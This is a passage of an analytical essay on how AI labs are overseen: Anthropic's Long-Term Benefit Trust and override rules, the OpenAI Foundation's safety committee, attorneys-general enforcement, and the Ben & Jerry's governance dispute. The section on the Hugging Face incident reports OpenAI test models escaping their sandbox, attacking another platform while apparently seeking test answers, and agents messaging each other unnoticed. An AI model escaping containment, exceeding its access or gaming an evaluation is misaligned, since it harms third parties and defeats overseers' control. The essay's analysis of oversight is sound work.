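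Some of the September rules had changed by December. The Trust still chooses a majority of the board, and Lichtenberg reports that the Class T share has no expiry date. Investors no longer have a seat, because the founders' share now controls all three seats that the Trust does not. Razavi could stay on the board, but in future her seat would depend on the founders. The September charter also gave the chief executive a tie-break and the trustees a right to advance notice. Companies usually adopt a new charter when they list, and loops expected Anthropic to do so. These terms bind the listed company only if the new charter repeats them.

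One complaint about the Trust is now mostly out of date. In early October loops objected that the trust agreement was still secret, as was a voting agreement that might have required the Trust to appoint directors in a particular way. Rijo's list of the exhibits to the October filing includes the trust and founder agreements, numbered 99.1 and 99.2, so anyone can now read the terms on which the trustees serve. Voting agreements between a private company's shareholders generally end when the company goes public, so the voting agreement probably matters less now.

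### Who can overrule the trustees

The Trust's designers provided three ways to change it. The trustees can agree on a change with Anthropic's board or with the other shareholders, and a large enough majority of shareholders can alter the Trust and its powers over the trustees' objections. The company's lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called this override clause a "failsafe" that protects shareholders against the trustees' actions. The required majority was to grow over time, as Anthropic gained experience with the arrangement and as more powerful technology made a firm commitment more necessary.

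Neither the lawyers nor Anthropic gave the percentages at first. In 2024 a critic obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published an analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Changing the clauses about the Trust required a special shareholder majority and the votes of at least 75% of the directors. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so any two directors could have blocked such a change.

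Until November 2025, shareholders could overrule the Trust with 75% of the votes, excluding the Trust's own shares and the non-voting preferred stock, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. They could also do so without reaching 75%, by winning separate majorities of the founders' shares and of the preferred stock. The founders and a bare majority of the investors could therefore have overruled the Trust together. Later reports gave a threshold of 85%, which fits the lawyers' account of a requirement that rises with time.

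By September 2026 the override had disappeared from the charter. The charter did allow the Class T share to be turned into ordinary stock, which would end the Trust's power, but only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any means of overruling the trustees must be in the trust agreement.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. This does not really contradict the 85% figure, which applied when Anthropic was private and investors had a good deal of the vote. Under today's division of general votes, the same rule would require the founders to win about 70% of everybody else's votes in addition to their own 50.1%. Mowshowitz was describing the company that was about to list, so his reading is the better guide to the present position. The trust agreement is the place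 to check the exact majorities, which matter because overruling the trustees would be far easier if it took half of the employees' votes rather than nine-tenths.

If he is right, the listing has moved the power to overrule the Trust from investors to the founders and staff, who are the people most likely to object if its directors dismiss Amodei. Amazon, Google and the pension funds that bought Class A shares have little prospect of ending the Trust, even if they are angry about lost profits, so it is better protected from investors than it was in 2023.

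The employees' Class E shares do not give them a veto over who runs Anthropic, so they cannot block a dismissal or reinstate Amodei. The filing's cover limits the shares to certain matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trustees, and the employees can refuse it.

Anthropic's employees might well refuse to help the founders weaken the Trust in order to release something reckless, since many of them joined because they cared about safety. Their refusal could stop the founders, a formal power that no group of employees at OpenAI has ever had. But employees would be much less likely to protect the Trust after it had caused the dismissal of a chief executive they admired. If they felt as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, they would probably give the founders all the votes they needed, and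 they could also threaten to leave.

Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep people at OpenAI from voting on its affairs, but the rule also takes the vote from a safety researcher who resigns in protest and joins another lab. If the most worried employees are the first to leave, the remaining voters will be more loyal to management than the workforce was before.

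Four of the seven founders must also agree on how to direct the Class F share, so Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two of the others. Even if the trustees were overruled, a dismissal would stand until somebody changed the directors and the new board reappointed Dario Amodei. That could easily take longer than the five days that OpenAI's board held out in 2023. Meanwhile, an interim chief executive would run the company while staff and customers waited to see who would win.

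Accounts also differ on whether the Trust can veto a change to the public benefit purpose in Anthropic's charter. Under Delaware law, the board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. The Class T share has no vote on general matters. The law does give a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would damage its special rights, but a new purpose would not affect the Trust's right to elect directors. So the Trust probably has no veto as a shareholder unless the charter specifically grants one. In practice, its four directors can block the change by declining to propose the amendment.

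That protection depends on all four directors being there to vote. If one of their seats fell vacant again and Amodei still had the chief executive's tie-breaking vote, he and the two directors outside those four seats could propose a new purpose. The founders could then use their share to approve it without any votes from the public.

### How the trustees have used their powers

The Trust was slow to fill its seats. It elected Kreps in May 2024, a year after it was created, and Hastings a year later. By late 2024 it appears to have been entitled to three of the board's five seats at the time, but it had filled only one. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 filled the last of its four seats. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, so the Trust's directors were a majority of the board for less than six weeks, and his seat was still empty more than four months later.

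Choosing a director can reasonably take time, because few people are suitable. A director of an AI company worth more than a trillion dollars should understand large organisations, have no important dealings with its suppliers or rivals, and be willing to stand up to its founders. But if the trustees had expected to need their majority, they would hardly have left it incomplete through a summer when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. They either trusted Amodei or did not think a missing vote would matter, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

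The trustees' choices of director suggest that they wanted experienced managers. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have between them run or helped to run Netflix, Microsoft and Novartis. Neither these directors nor the four current trustees made their names in AI safety. Mowshowitz says the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body, which seems fair. Such people may be good at noticing that a chief executive is misleading his board, as Altman was accused of doing, but they are less well placed to notice that a safety test is badly designed.

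The two trustees who joined in 2026 add relevant experience. Bernanke spent eight years running the Federal Reserve, which has to make unpopular decisions despite complaints from politicians and markets. Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on national security. He is the closest of the four to a technical specialist and could at least tell when someone was avoiding a technical question.

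In the spring of 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. The trustees reportedly advised the company on limiting the release, and this is the best-known case of their influencing a product. The advice may have been valuable, but it is little evidence of the Trust's strength, because Anthropic's management was already inclined to be careful with that model. A harder test would be a dispute in which the trustees wanted a limit and Amodei did not, but none has become public. The Trust is also not known to have removed a director.

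The Trust also publishes very little for a body that elects most of the board. Its commentary takes up two pages (17–18) of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company's president introduces. The company intends to produce a report like this every year.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that shareholders could overrule the trustees on terms that nobody outside had seen. After reading the charter, the critic thought slightly better of the arrangement, mainly because the charter held no nasty surprises, but kept every original concern in some form. The terms are now largely public, and investors have lost most of their power. The underlying objection remains, however, because the founders and staff may now be able to overrule the trustees instead.

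Anthropic's lawyers could reply that they had promised only "a kind of modest experiment", and that it was prudent to leave a way out because the institution was new and had no record to show whether its trustees would be wise. "Powerless" is also too strong. The Trust can put four people on the board who owe their seats to nobody at Anthropic, and those four can dismiss the chief executive at any time, though critics can fairly doubt whether the dismissal would last. The lawyers also expected the override to become harder to use as the technology grew more powerful. If the founders and a friendly workforce are now enough to use it, it may have become easier in the situation that matters most.

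Money could also put pressure on the four directors without any change to the Trust. Rijo reports that the contracts published with the October filing allow Google to make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, though the company has blacked out the targets. If the board held back a model for six months, Anthropic might miss one of them. Anthropic has enough cash to manage without Google's money for a while, but directors would know before they voted that a delay could put that money at risk. Sharma advises investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, and the trustees have at least as much reason to find out.

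The Trust's position should strengthen as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have left for the Class F share to lapse. By then, the chief executive may well be someone the Trust's directors hired. Unlike Dario Amodei, that person would have no sister on the board and no part in a controlling share, and so would be much easier to dismiss. But the share lapses only after five of the seven founders leave, and all seven were still members when the company listed.

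## How the OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general oversee OpenAI

Members of the public could not sue Anthropic's trustees for neglecting the public interest. The OpenAI Foundation, however, is a charity, and a state's attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can sue a charity's directors on the public's behalf. Two attorneys general can claim this role at OpenAI: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates.

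This gave them a say when OpenAI decided to restructure. Its first plan, published in December 2024, would have taken away the Foundation's control over the business and left it making grants for health care, education and science. Jennings spent more than a year on her review and worked with Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI dropped the first plan and kept the Foundation in charge. In return for 20 commitments, the attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan, which took effect on 28 October 2025.

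### Who can appoint and remove the company's directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N stock. As long as it holds these shares, nobody else can appoint a director. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

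The Foundation also received 26% of the company's ordinary shares, and it can vote them to protect a director. To remove that director, opponents would then need 66.7% of all votes from the remaining 74%, or nine in every ten votes the Foundation doesn't hold. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Investors could still punish a director for stopping a profitable product, which might deter other directors from doing the same.

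Further rules prevent the company from bypassing the Foundation. Under the memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create a new class of shares that can elect directors, issue more Class N stock or change its stated mission. The Foundation can give up its Class N stock only if its own board decides to.

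How much these powers protect the mission depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain argues that if most directors were loyal to the company first, the powers would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The campaign cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers to defend against a takeover by Elon Musk.

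### From the safety committee to the chief executive

The Foundation's most direct influence over OpenAI's products comes through its Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all of its board and committee meetings and must receive whatever information its directors receive.

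Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for models with dangerous abilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group first judges whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Altman or his stand-in then decides whether the company will release it. If he decides to release the model, the committee can still demand more safeguards or halt the release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

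If Altman went ahead anyway, the company would be in breach of that contract, but the committee could not dismiss him. It would have to turn to OpenAI Group's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. They could order him to stop and dismiss him if he refused. If they backed him, the Foundation's full board could replace them.

The two boards share so many members that this last step would rarely help. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by campaigners, lists 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. If Altman and four others on the company's board wanted to release the model, they would win there by five votes to four. Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, could join the four opponents and win the Foundation's vote by six to five. If only three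 company directors opposed the release, the opponents would lose on both boards.

So far, OpenAI's managers seem to have given way much earlier. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models too. He said there had been no pushback. In its September review of the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Some of the delays may predate the restructuring, because the committee already existed in 2024. The testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release when management is willing to listen, but weaker evidence of what would happen if Altman thought the committee was wrong.

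The extent of the committee's authority is also uncertain. Neither its contract with the company nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out its powers is public, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt a release. It also gives the committee oversight of the company's "processes and practices" for development, which may or may not include the power to stop a training run.

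The duty to consider only the mission still allows directors to vote for a quick release. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A director could sincerely believe that humanity will fare better if OpenAI builds AGI before a less careful rival does, and vote on that basis. A director could also argue that the mission depends on the revenue from a release, but it would be improper to argue for the release because investors want that revenue.

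The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the attorneys general made the company adopt, helps somewhat here. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. But Not For Private Gain points out that this promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind OpenAI.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

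Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets, including those that charities from other states hold in California. Either could ask a court to intervene if the Foundation's directors betrayed its purpose. Not For Private Gain argues that they could do so if the directors failed to remove a company director who was undermining the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

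Charity law does not let either attorney general dismiss Altman. An attorney general would have to persuade a judge to act against the Foundation's directors. The Foundation would then have to press the company's directors to act against him. Because judges defer to directors' honest decisions, the attorney general would need evidence that commercial motives had swayed the Foundation's directors. It would therefore help if the attorneys general required the committee to record its reasons for every important decision, as the campaign has urged.

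The 20 commitments give the attorneys general more specific terms to enforce. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The Foundation must notify him before it materially changes the safety committee's authority. Changes of control and other major changes require 21 days' notice, which begins only once his office has all the material facts. He can hire experts to review those changes at the Foundation's expense.

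The memorandum sets no fine or other automatic penalty for a broken commitment. The California Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve any dispute, so Bonta would have to sue and ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, and he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". If OpenAI had misled him, he could try to reopen the restructuring. But a court would hesitate to undo a structure that investors have since relied on, so this threat is probably more useful in negotiations than at trial.

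Delaware's announcement lists similar commitments, also without penalties. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

OpenAI's staff and investors neither appoint nor pay the attorneys general, so they are far more insulated from the company than a board is. But a state also wants to keep a large employer. The memorandum opens with OpenAI's thousands of jobs and the more than a billion dollars a year it contributes to California's economy, and the first commitment is to keep both headquarters in the state. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta counted this among the concessions he had won. Because he has publicly celebrated OpenAI's staying, its ability to threaten to leave gives it some leverage over him.

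State charity offices are also small. They spend much of their time on fraudulent fundraising and badly run local charities, and few could judge a frontier lab's safety tests. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help her review the restructuring. Bonta can charge the Foundation for experts only on changes that need 21 days' notice, which do not include releasing a model.

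### Directors with two loyalties

Between meetings, the attorneys general depend on the Foundation to watch the company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors owe separate duties to the charity and to a company with outside investors. OpenAI must train them every year on the difference. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

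Several directors also have business interests tied to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, owns part of the chip company Cerebras, as do Altman and Greg Brockman. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

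Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. By September 2026 its shares were worth close to $200 billion, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost it about $20 billion that it could otherwise have given away. According to OpenAI, it also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the safety committee towards speed. Although the Foundation would spend the money on good causes such as medical research, it still has much the same interest in growth as any other large shareholder.

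Even fully independent directors would need help to oversee a company with thousands of employees. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help with oversight, although it had hired people to make grants. It had no chief executive either. At the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation can reasonably do without its own laboratory, but its part-time directors must judge the company's research and need somebody to check it for them.

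The Foundation could fix this quickly. OpenAI Group must provide it with reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Borrowed employees would be checking their own employer's work, so the committee would also need some staff of its own.

Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments and judged that OpenAI had kept five. It presumed that OpenAI had kept another eight, largely because there was no sign that it hadn't. It marked three as possibly broken: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for an independent majority on the company's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign opposed the restructuring, and a more sympathetic reviewer might have graded OpenAI more generously. But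 any outside reviewer would have had to presume a lot, because the meetings with the attorneys general and most of the committee's work are private.

OpenAI soon addressed one of the complaints, that it had not yet named a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, and also became a member of the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. Christiano and Kolter give the committee at least two members who can read a technical report critically.

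### The Hugging Face incident and the training pauses

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

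OpenAI had missed several warnings. Not For Private Gain recounts that in May a team noticed agents exchanging messages but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

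These were decisions about safety and security, where the Foundation is supposed to have final authority. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings. If the committee knew about them and let the tests continue, it made a serious mistake. If it did not know, the fault may be that Kolter's right to information covers only what the company shares with its own directors. Staff are unlikely to report a problem to the board if they think it is minor, so he may never learn of it.

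After the attack, OpenAI announced a pause in frontier training on 18 August (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. From 20 September to 1 October, it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

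The committee's part in the two pauses is unclear. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but not that it had ordered a halt. If the company's managers decided on the pauses themselves, they deserve some credit for caution, but the pauses would then be little evidence of whether the Foundation could have forced a halt on managers who wanted to continue.

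At the time of the campaign's September review, OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework, which dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a model. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed requiring labs to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This could help the committee more than another formal power would, because part-time directors cannot follow thousands of experiments but can read a written safety argument and refuse to approve it.

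### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and announced a subpoena at the end of the month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

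OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its test environments more strictly and adding monitoring, and that the July attack had not affected customer data or its products. The claims against OpenAI are still allegations, which it will be able to contest in court.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which also apply to companies without a charitable parent. Bonta could therefore bring a similar case against Anthropic, and *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported that he was also "looking very closely" at that company. The attorneys general used charity law to win the concessions of 2025, but this suit, the most forceful step either has publicly taken against OpenAI, did not require it.

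The dispute also casts doubt on how much Bonta learns through the memorandum. OpenAI had already agreed to give his office "timely information about its operations" and to make senior managers available every quarter. Yet he says that when he demanded details of the incidents, the company sent mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, his office could not get a full list of the incidents even with regular meetings and the power to issue subpoenas.

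Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far more if the court counted a violation for every customer whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants the company to surrender any profits from the violations. A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. Altman would have to obey it whatever his directors or investors thought, and his staff could not cancel it by threatening to resign.

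Bonta's suit against the Foundation is awkward because he is also responsible for protecting its charitable assets, and any penalty it pays will leave less money for charity. He evidently thinks that the Foundation, as OpenAI's overseer, shares the blame. The complaint contains a warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" that matches a sentence in Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board.

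### What a stock listing would change

OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation would still appoint the directors if it kept its Class N stock, and it would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken those shares. OpenAI could probably claim the same exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules as Anthropic, because one holder elects its board, but the memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors.

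Selling new shares, however, would dilute the Foundation's stake and make it easier for investors to remove directors. If the stake fell from 26% to 15%, investors would need about 78% of the remaining votes to remove a director the Foundation supported, compared with 90% before. The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's share price, which could fall within minutes if the committee halted an important release.

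The committee's powers are less secure than the Foundation's shares, because they depend on a contract between two organisations with nearly the same directors. Those directors could agree to narrow it before a listing to reassure investors. They would have to notify Bonta, but the memorandum does not require his consent. He could object that before the restructuring OpenAI had promised an approval right "consistent with current practice". A judge would then have to determine what that practice was from records the public has never seen.

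Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract would both survive a listing. It suggested doing so in the company's first annual report on its mission, which was due around the end of October 2026. A prospectus would be a better place, because investors can sue a company and its directors over false statements in it. OpenAI might also have to publish the contract itself, as Anthropic did with its trust agreement.

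## Whether overseers should themselves be removable

Shareholders cannot vote out the OpenAI Foundation's directors, but a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Whether such an override is wise depends on how mission guardians like these are likely to fail. Most critics expect them to give in to the people who supply the company's money and talent. Fried and Reiter accept that danger but argue that guardians may also go too far, because they answer to nobody.

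Investors can pay ordinary directors in shares and replace them if the price falls. Both sides agree that nobody can pay or judge a guardian that way, because nobody can measure the benefit to humanity from one year to the next. The critics think that commercial pressure will guide the guardians instead, while Fried and Reiter think that the guardians' own convictions might.

### Why guardians might do too little

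Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, doubts that a lab can limit investors' influence for long, because labs need enormous sums and the people who provide them usually want some control in return. Binding the board with a detailed contract would not solve this, since a contract could forbid particular deals but could not specify which chief executive to hire or when to fire one. The board has to make those decisions as they arise, so the mission depends on the directors' character, which outsiders can hardly judge.

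Even a board insulated from investors may drift from its mission, and Tallarita asks who would then stop it. He wants labs to give outsiders the power and the incentive to enforce the mission, though he admits this may be impossible. Board Agenda quotes his conclusion that inventive corporate structures cannot, in the long run, replace public control of catastrophic risks.

The accountability that does exist can push overseers towards profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the shareholders who can enforce Anthropic's trust agreement might sue trustees who cost them money, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed an unsafe but profitable product.

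DeepMind had even less protection. According to Tallarita, its founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its work on artificial general intelligence. DeepMind's leaders later asked for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one, and nobody outside Google had the power to require it.

Anthropic's record gives some support to the critics. The company used to promise to pause work on a model it classed as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. The Trust did not prevent this change. The trustees may have given in, or they may have believed that pausing alone would achieve nothing. Outsiders can seldom tell which, so the "too little" criticism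 is hard to prove in any single case.

### Why guardians might do too much

To show that an arrangement has failed, Fried and Reiter need cases in which the guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission, as the guardians understood it. They call this outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". It is not enough that guardians block a lucrative product and investors lose billions, because investors knew that the guardians might put the mission first.

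Fried and Reiter claim that it has happened at both companies where investors could not remove the guardians. An article in Lawfare raises a related worry, that nonprofit boards might be too cautious and delay very large benefits from AI. But the guardians in Fried and Reiter's cases acted boldly and lost.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for its progressive campaigning as well as its products. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 and, to win the deal, agreed to let others control part of the company's governance.

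The new board had 11 seats. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who held one seat, and filled one other. Independent directors held the remaining nine. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one. Unilever controlled finances and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably thought would damage the brand. Many decisions, such as where to sell ice cream, involved both Unilever's responsibilities and the board's.

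For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board released flavours in support of progressive causes. According to the directors, they also objected in 2008 to the planned closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open. They sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not.

A dispute over Israel ended this peace. Avi Zinger, a businessman who had held the Israeli licence since the late 1980s, also sold ice cream in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In about 2014, activists began pressing the board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. Zinger could not simply stop delivering there, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on where they live.

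On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had inserted a sentence in the announcement, against the board's wishes, saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that the sentence did not reflect their position.

Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their mandate. The company's articles described its mission as "nonpartisan", and the priorities agreed in 2000 included sustainable farming and charitable giving. But the directors could also point to the articles, which mentioned eliminating injustice in "international communities". Guardians with an open-ended mission can usually find words in it to support what they already want to do.

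### The backlash and the 2022 deal

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger, some Israeli consumers and some Unilever shareholders sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

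The cost to Unilever is harder to establish than Fried and Reiter suggest. They report that a rapid fall in its shares wiped out almost $10 billion, when the company was worth about $150 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results that same week, and the headline of the news story they cite attributes the fall to commodity prices. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but that longer period included more unrelated bad news, such as Unilever's failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. Fried and Reiter cite a Reuters story whose headline mentions the GSK bid and the arrival of an activist investor, but not ice cream. By Gioino's count, the states sold almost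 $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of Unilever's value.

Still, Unilever lost money and faced lawsuits over the episode, which also took up a great deal of management time. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had met Jope in late 2021 and advised him to end the boycott.

Before the directors tried to end the sales, Zinger had held a licence that the company could decline to renew. Their attempt led to a settlement in June 2022, in which Unilever gave him everything he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including rights to the brand's name in Hebrew and Arabic. He could now sell the ice cream for as long as he liked.

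The directors sued in July and settled that December. In return, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights organisations that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent, and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. A later amendment set the almond purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Fried and Reiter treat these payments as a cost that the directors extracted from Unilever. For the directors, they were also a partial success, so "the opposite of their mission" fairly describes what happened to the sales but not everything the directors achieved.

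### How the owner removed the directors anyway

The settlement led to further disputes. Unilever refused to approve Mittal's chosen charities, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. The directors sued again in November 2024. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws as the split took effect. The new bylaws limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which forced out Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and by early 2026 only the owner's two appointees remained.

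The former directors have challenged these changes in court, with limited success so far. A federal judge threw out major parts of their case on 21 August (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Each side blames the other for the collapse. Magnum alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Cohen says Magnum is ruining the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump, while Magnum insists that the brand is still a bold voice for social justice (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*).

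Before the purge, van den Hoek (2025) judged in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the directors' formal control of their own seats had proved "surprisingly resilient", much more so than Unilever's contractual promises. That was a reasonable view after 25 years, but within months of its publication the new owner had emptied those seats by changing the bylaws.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote that the purge might make the directors look accountable. They answer that its legality is in dispute and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if the directors could not be removed. If Magnum wins, it will have had a kind of unwritten override clause, with no required majority or waiting period. That is worse for everyone than a written clause, because neither side knew that the directors could be removed, so Unilever endured years of conflict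 and the directors had no reason to compromise.

### OpenAI as the second case

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Sam Altman. OpenAI's directors put the company at risk. When the chief strategy officer told them they could not have a duty to let the company fail, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Altman returned, most of the directors left, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later quit to start competing companies. According to Gioino, neither gave their new company a guardian.

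The risk to investors in this case passed. The interrupted employee share sale went ahead three months later, and investors who kept their shares did extremely well.

The damage to the mission is also uncertain, because it depends on what the directors were trying to do. Fried and Reiter write that safety was "apparently" part of their motive, but concede that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. Helen Toner instead stressed doubts about his honesty and his resistance to oversight in her testimony. If those were the directors' reasons, they still failed, since Altman returned with a friendlier board, but the departure of safety researchers was a side effect rather than the opposite of what they intended.

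No one knows what would have happened if the directors had not dismissed Altman. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year, so he might well have left anyway. OpenAI's commercial growth would probably have driven out some cautious researchers under any board. The failed dismissal may have hastened these departures, but it probably did not cause them all.

### How much three companies can show

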